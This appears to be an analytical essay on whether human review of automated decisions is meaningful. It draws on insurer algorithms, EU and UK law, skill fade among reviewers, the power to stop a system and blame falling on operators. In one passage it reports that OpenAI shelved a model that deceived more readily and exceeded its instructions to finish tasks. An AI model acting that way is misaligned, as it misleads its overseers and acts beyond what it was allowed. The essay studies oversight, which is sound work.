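Social Media Today, a trade news site, criticized the Board for deciding so few cases the previous year, when it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions. The site also reported the Board's reply that it picks cases of wider relevance, so a change in policy can resolve thousands of others without a hearing.

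Some of the Oversight Board's cases support that reply. Its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, describes a Colombian cartoon about police violence that a human reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images. Software then removed the cartoon wherever anyone posted it. The case led Meta to set up a team to manage these banks and a way to detect when one starts catching large numbers of harmless posts, changes that could protect many other users.

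The Board also persuaded Meta to let people explain a post when they appeal, for instance by saying it was satire. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80 per cent of those appealing added an explanation. This gives millions of people a small part of what a hearing offers, but it helps them only if whoever decides the appeal considers the explanation.

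The wider effect depends on Meta carrying out the recommendations, and the headline figures are generous. The five-year report puts the share implemented at 75 per cent, but the annual report's similar figure of 74 per cent includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Of the 317 recommendations made by August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 and partly implemented 47, about a third in total.

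The effects of a recommendation may be hard to measure even when Meta adopts it. Meta used to remove many posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", when they referred to people it had designated as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team looked at posts with over 50,000 views and counted 19.5 per cent more per day that contained the word. The team compared spring and summer 2024 with the following autumn and winter, so events in the Middle East may explain part of the rise. The rise also doesn't necessarily mean that Meta made more correct decisions.

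Meta seems content with the arrangement. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". The Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It has some protection from Meta, because members serve fixed terms and Meta can't withdraw money it has already committed to the Board's trust. But the funding runs only through 2027, and Meta decides whether to renew it. No other platform has set up anything similar.

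Appeals Centre Europe settles individual disputes between users and platforms out of court, under the EU's Digital Services Act. Unlike the Board's rulings, its decisions don't bind the platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content the Centre needed for an independent review in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts.

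The Oversight Board also found in June that one account ban raised "serious questions" about due process at Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Someone who loses an account can lose years of messages and photographs, so a hearing is more justified in these cases than in most disputes about a single post.

For a city, the Board is a good model for finding faulty rules but a poor one for correcting individual mistakes. A panel that hears three cases a week could choose one because it affects hundreds of other tenants, but those tenants would still need somewhere to appeal.

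### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023, the US news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment justified. If it isn't, a company doctor can refuse to pay. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50.

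At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A mismatch could mean a billing error or an unusual patient whose doctor had a good reason for the test. The medical record might show which, but the reviewing doctors reportedly signed the refusals without opening it.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. A wrong refusal after treatment does less harm than one that stops an operation, but the patient may still get the bill and may avoid the next test because of it.

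An internal document reportedly estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. On that estimate, no one would ever properly read 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals. The insurer also has little reason to look for mistakes if it saves money on every one that goes unchallenged.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others go ahead, including claims that Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director and that members didn't get one. The judge didn't decide whether those claims were true.

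### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares an older patient with past patients to estimate how long the patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family says it had to pay for about a year of care.

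UnitedHealth responds that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. It says the estimate is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that doctors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the tool's prediction. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if managers averaged the target over a caseload, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten another's. If the report is right, staff had very little freedom to use their authority to depart from the estimate.

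The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and that they win more than 90 per cent of those appeals. Of 100,000 refusals, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. From these figures alone, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 0.2 per cent to almost 100, because nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Critics often describe the reversal rate as a 90 per cent error rate, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the same rate may not apply to the other refusals. UnitedHealth could narrow the range by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

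In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He also let the families sue without first exhausting Medicare's slow appeals process. Like the Cigna case, this one may depend on what an insurer means when it promises that a doctor will decide, rather than on how accurate the software is.

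Regulators have addressed part of the problem. In February 2024, the US Medicare agency told private plans that they can't end a patient's rehabilitation solely because an algorithm predicted a shorter stay. Since January 2025, California has required a qualified health professional to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. Neither rule sets a minimum time for the decision.

### Europe's data protection law

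Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has rights close to those of a hearing: they can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

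Organisations may be tempted to get around the word "solely" by adding a token human. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance they finalised in 2018. They want a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count. On the reported facts, spending 1.2 seconds on a case without opening the file would clearly fail to meet this standard.

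In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. As Baum and Laux note, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract.

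Without that ruling, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company. The bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly decided nothing. Similarly, if a city buys risk scores from a supplier and an official nearly always follows them, the official's signature may not be enough. The court did not specify how often an official would have to follow the score for this to apply.

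The same court strengthened the right to reasons in February 2025, in a case about a phone company that had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that a company using automated decisions must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data in terms that person can understand, and that providing a formula isn't enough.

Article 22 remains the law in its original form, but it could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states' governments had removed the rewrite from an early draft of their position. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the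 governments' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the city's housing software uses AI to judge who is eligible for benefits, it is probably a high-risk system.

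These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July. According to National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and policing. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

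Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to have complied with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts only one such standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce the oversight the Act requires. This is a little unfair to Article 14, which describes in some detail the abilities an overseer needs. But it doesn't specify how an organisation should show that a particular overseer has those abilities, which a good standard could do.

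### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so by regulation.

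California's privacy regulator has written the most precise test of the four. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The regulations apply to businesses, so they wouldn't bind a city housing office.

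A business that uses the technology without such a person generally has to let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider the information they submit and be able to overturn the decision. A company can therefore have a person review every case or only the cases that people appeal.

| | Knowledge | Evidence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
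| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | Power to change the decision | No minimum |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Understanding of the system's abilities and limits; training | Ability to interpret the output; no express duty to read the whole file | Power to disregard, override or stop | No minimum |
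| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Extent of profiling must be considered | Not specified | No minimum |
| California's rules (from January 2027 for existing users) | Ability to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Power to make or change the decision | No minimum |

A fixed minimum review time would be hard to write into law, since one that suits a housing dispute would be absurdly long for a parking fine. But time is the easiest of the four to measure. If a doctor says they analysed a claim, a regulator will struggle to disprove it without a log showing that the file was open for only one second.

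### Review that passes the test and changes nothing

None of these tests measures whether the reviewer improves the decisions. A reviewer who understands the software, reads the whole file, can change any result and has an hour for each case would probably pass all four, regardless of how many errors she catches or how many correct results she wrongly overrides. The tests also don't require a comparison with what would have happened without her.

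There is a reasonable case for leaving the average rate at which reviewers catch errors out of the legal test. A court hearing one tenant's complaint needs to know whether somebody properly considered her evidence. Knowing that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors on average wouldn't help her. But a city deciding whether to keep the review role needs to know the average as well.

The EDPS comes closer to measuring results in its 2025 paper on human oversight, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. It also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when their staff rely heavily on its suggestions. Its example is Durham police in England, whose officers made the final decisions but frequently followed a tool that rated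 suspects' risk of reoffending.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to reduce the risks to the people affected. The legal tests cover much of the first three but largely omit the fourth.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending suggests why intentions matter. Some received recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More training in how the software works probably wouldn't have changed that. In the city's case,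 it would help if the housing panel didn't report to the manager whose budget benefits from each cut.

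## Keeping reviewers skilled and able to stop the system

A reviewer who wants to protect people and has every legal power to do so can still be out of practice. Suppose the city's chat assistant flags four serious threats a year and six duty officers share the rota. Each officer handles a threat about once every 18 months and has a 48 per cent chance of handling none in a given year, so the officer on duty that Friday afternoon may never have dealt with one.

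The payment clerk has too many cases to read. Sending reviewers fewer cases helps them concentrate but gives them less practice for the case that matters. If the software settles every easy case, reviewers also stop seeing the ordinary files that taught them what an unusual one looks like.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever is too hard to automate. The operator's job is then mainly to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

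Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

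Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The housing panel may be in the same position if its current members decided claims themselves before the software arrived but their successors will only ever work with it.

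Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Training budgets are easiest to cut for the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, but Bainbridge concluded that these systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is mainly an argument, and its clearest evidence that skills fade is about manual control. Skill at reading a tenancy file may not fade in the same way as skill at controlling a chemical process.

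Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that an agent's user is often also its overseer, so the person who should object to a step is the one who wants the job finished. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours smooth plans that are harder to question.

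They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is a reason to doubt that people will adapt, but it doesn't show how much skill they lose. The slogan also fits a programmer who approves an agent's actions all day better than it fits the housing panel. The panel's skills are at risk mostly because of the work it no longer does, so hearing more cases might improve them.

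### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Some of the best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on their screen as they work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

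The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

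| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no significant lasting loss or gain in either group. It was too small to rule out a modest loss, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary.

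A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, although AI remained in use in the other rooms. But doctors may have improved over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Factors other than the doctors' skill may have changed in Poland. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the later detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection, the later patients may have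 had fewer adenomas.

If the doctors did get worse, it happened within about three months, even though they had 27.6 years of experience on average. I doubt they forgot what an adenoma looks like that quickly. It seems more likely that they searched less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect reduced motivation and focus, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI.

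*Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. This one study is enough to justify simple precautions, but not to assume that every reviewer is losing skill.

### What might keep a reviewer in practice

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, mostly as proposals, and call for researchers to test them. Each remedy below has more reasoning than evidence behind it.

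A half-hour drill every month would give each duty officer 12 practice threats a year, compared with less than one real threat, and would take 36 hours of staff time a year across all six officers. Bainbridge thought that a crude simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. An old message and a mock file would probably be enough for officers to practise judgement, but to practise meeting the deadline they need a real clock and a manager who doesn't answer the phone.

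Because trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has imagined, Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies, using events known to the trainer but not to the trainee. If every drill ends with a genuine threat, officers may learn to call the police too readily, so some drills should turn out to be false alarms. Some should also contain too little evidence for anyone to be sure.

Regular unaided work is the most direct way to keep a skill in use. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The Polish results suggest that this may not be enough on its own. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection fell, whatever the cause.

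Unaided practice can also harm the people whose cases reviewers practise on. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI. It is safer for the reviewer to work through the case and record her verdict before opening the software's answer. The housing panel already gets some of this practice if its members take turns reading the full file without the summary.

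Rotating reviewers through ordinary cases gives them more practice. A panel member could spend two days a month deciding routine housing claims from the original documents. That should keep her familiar with the rules, the forms and how tenants describe their lives. She won't learn to spot a forged rent receipt if she never sees one, so she would still need drills for rare problems. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between aided and unaided versions of the same task.

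Bainbridge considers feedback on outcomes essential because people learn by finding out whether what they did worked. With few cases, though, reviewers can draw the wrong lesson from outcomes. Suppose 2 per cent of the threats an officer dismisses would lead to violence, and she dismisses five in a year. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the five leads to violence, so she may conclude that threats are never serious. One terrible outcome can have the opposite effect, as when the less skilled bail judges became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant's violent arrest.

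The city could reduce this problem by pooling cases with other cities and giving officers feedback on the facts of each case as well as its outcome. An officer who assumed that someone else had used the tenant's account could learn within a week whether that was true, even if no violence followed.

### What a reviewer needs in order to stop something

Skill is of little use to a reviewer whose objection has no effect. She needs a technical way to stop the system, a safe default while her objection is being resolved, protection from reprisal, an allowance for delay, and a clear rule on who can overrule her and how they record the decision.

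A reviewer can have full power under the rules but lack the technical means to use it. Suppose the software sends benefit cuts to the payment system at six o'clock, and only the supplier's engineers can remove one. The panel could rule for a tenant at five, and her benefit could still be cut that night. OpenAI describes a stronger arrangement for its GPT-6 Astra model, a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This presumably means that employees can't start using a model until it has passed tests of whether it behaves as intended. In the housing office, the equivalent would be a hold that the panel can place itself. Officers should use the hold in drills, partly to find out whether it works. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

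A safe default gives the reviewer time to think. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead. A failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. When a benefit is disputed, the safe default is usually to keep paying it. Switching off software that sends out heating engineers in January could leave people freezing, so the city needs an older version or a paper list to fall back on.

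Protection from reprisal has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If the city wants officers to act on a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, nine out of ten stops made at that threshold will be unnecessary. Officers will learn to wait for stronger evidence if their annual appraisals count each of those stops as a mistake. The city should judge a stop by what the officer knew at the time. It should also prevent anyone whose targets are harmed by her stops from influencing her pay or promotion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and barring people who benefit from an approval from reviewing it.

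If a new version of the software saves the city £3,000 a day, delaying it for two weeks costs £42,000. A housing manager who has to find that money in this year's budget will argue against every delay. The council could set money aside in advance and let reviewers use it without asking, as long as they can still stop something dangerous when the fund is empty. It also helps to say what would end the delay. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for them. It restarted one large run under those requirements on 28 August.

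Finally, if a manager can reverse any stop with a phone call, the reviewer's authority is only formal. One named person should be able to overrule her, and it should not be the person whose deadline is at risk. The stop should remain in force until that person has written down the reasons for overruling her. The record should keep the reviewer's recommendation in her own words, and a copy should go to someone outside the department, such as the council's auditor.

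### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that its alignment test scores were poor. Compared with its predecessors, it deceived more readily and more often went beyond its instructions to finish a task.

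Stopping the release meant giving up what people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The improvement and the danger were closely related. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

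The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can find a serious problem before release and that the company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of one, so its review is not a pure formality. Whether the decision is also good evidence of a strong review process depends on how bad the model was. If a strong process would stop such a model 60 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent, someone who began with 50 per cent confidence that the process was strong should now be 75 per cent confident. But if the model was so bad that a strong process would stop it 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 80 per cent, their confidence should rise only to 54 per cent.

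"Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a close call, which would make the refusal more impressive. Jackson's account of poor scores and more deception suggests the decision was easier. Outsiders would need the scores and the pass mark in place before the tests to tell which description is more accurate.

The refusal is also little evidence of whether the safety staff could have stopped the release against senior management's wishes, because nobody had to use that authority if everyone agreed. The timing may have made agreement easier. NPR reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to alert the police and managers decided against it.

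One refusal also isn't enough to tell how many unsafe models the same process would approve. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models earlier that September, and the share of unsafe models the process catches also depends on whether those approvals were right. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. If OpenAI's managers had chosen to release the model despite the test results, a safety reviewer who disagreed would have needed someone outside the company with the power to stop them.

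## When a review role mainly absorbs blame

A reviewer who lacks the power to stop a system may still have to answer for what it does. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the reviewer's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because people still regard it as sound and blame the nearest human operator. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

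### Two accidents and an exception

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed and then jammed open, so cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the blockages that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times reported that human error was mainly to blame. A presidential commission described wider failings, but it too wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

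Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

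Elish argues that certification made the pilots the obvious culprits. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the autopilot and crew together, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's error.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong had also been patients' complaints of pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, if the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

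A handful of accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish is writing about public perceptions in America, not legal liability. The operators in her two main cases did make mistakes, but it is harder to judge how much of the blame they deserved. A later accident provides much better evidence on that.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet.

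The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software made no allowance for jaywalkers, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded its record of her movements, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing the road.

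The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because they worried about false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

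Uber's management had removed other protections. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The company had no safety division. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

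She was breaking the same rule. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. By a rough calculation, a driver going 45 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed would stop in about 170 feet. The car first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, so a driver watching the road had more than two and a half seconds to notice her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists insufficient reaction time among the causes. The alert did leave too little time to react, but the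 operator's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert.

Before investigators had published any findings, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. When the NTSB released its evidence in November, the county attorney still hadn't decided whether to charge the driver, according to Arizona Public Radio (2019). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

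Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability fell on her too. This seems to conflict with Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, which notes that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. But only the employee was held criminally liable, although investigators had traced the crash to Uber's decisions as well as hers. She was in a moral crumple zone even though she was also at fault.

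### How blame reaches the reviewer

Reviewers can end up in the same position without breaking any rule. Suppose a housing officer has always chosen which tenants to investigate, worked out any cut in benefit and written the letter herself, and then the city buys software.

1. Control moves to the system. The software now picks the tenants, calculates the cuts and drafts the letters.
2. The signature stays with the person. The council's rules still say that an officer decides, so she has to approve every cut. She gets 150 a day, which leaves about three minutes for each.
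3. The procedure records an approval. The log shows her name, the time and the word "reviewed". It doesn't show the daily target, or that her manager complained the last time she fell behind.
4. After a failure, the inquiry finds human error. A tenant loses her flat. The investigator establishes that the evidence was in the file, that the officer could have refused the cut and that she approved it. All of this is true, and a training course for the officer costs less than new software.

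If 1 per cent of the cuts are wrong and the officer catches 60 per cent of those, she will approve about 120 wrong cuts in a year of 200 working days. The city could have predicted that total before she started, but each wrong approval looks like a careless mistake when examined alone.

Control can continue to shift from the officer to the software after it is introduced, even though the officer's job description may stay the same. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When the answers later went wrong, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

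Official inquiries often look further than the fourth step suggests. The Three Mile Island commission, the French air accident investigators and the NTSB all described faults in design or management. The focus on the operators came mostly from the press and the prosecutors. A city department has less protection against a narrow inquiry, especially if the manager who bought the software also investigates its mistakes.

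### When the promise of review gets a bad system approved

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that human review can do harm much earlier, when a government decides whether to adopt an algorithm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his objection that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In Green's view, these policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and allow agencies to "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

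Suppose the city's officers get 4 per cent of benefit decisions wrong, and a supplier offers software that gets 10 per cent wrong. When a councillor objects, the supplier replies that an officer will check every decision, and the council buys the software without asking how many errors she will catch. If she catches 30 per cent of the errors and changes no correct decisions, 7 per cent of decisions will still be wrong. That is better than the software alone but worse than the original 4 per cent. If the council would have refused the software without her review, adding the review has left tenants worse off.

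Wilson and colleagues call the use of such reassurances "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also describe a legal incentive for it in a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn. The law would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so suppliers had a reason to say that a human was involved.

Green's argument depends on what governments would have done without the promise of review, which is hard to test. His claim that there is no evidence of improvement is also too sweeping, since Allegheny County's call screeners did resist their tool's wrong scores. Still, a council couldn't assume from this that its own officers would do as well. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. That seems right, and it would have forced the supplier to answer the councillor's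 objection with a number.

### Three arrangements and how they fail

Chiodo and colleagues classify review roles using the "oracle machine" from the theory of computation. This is an imaginary computer that can pause and ask an outside source a question. In their scheme, the reviewer is the source, and a question is "real" only if the answer can change which results remain possible. They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner.

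| Arrangement | What the person can change | Route planner | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Whether the process continues or stops | Accept or reject one route | Fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | The final result, with one answer | Choose from several routes | A confusing screen, too little time, one biased judgement |
| Involved interaction | The course of the work, with many answers | Plan the trip together from the start | Unclear roles, tiredness, many exchanges that change little |

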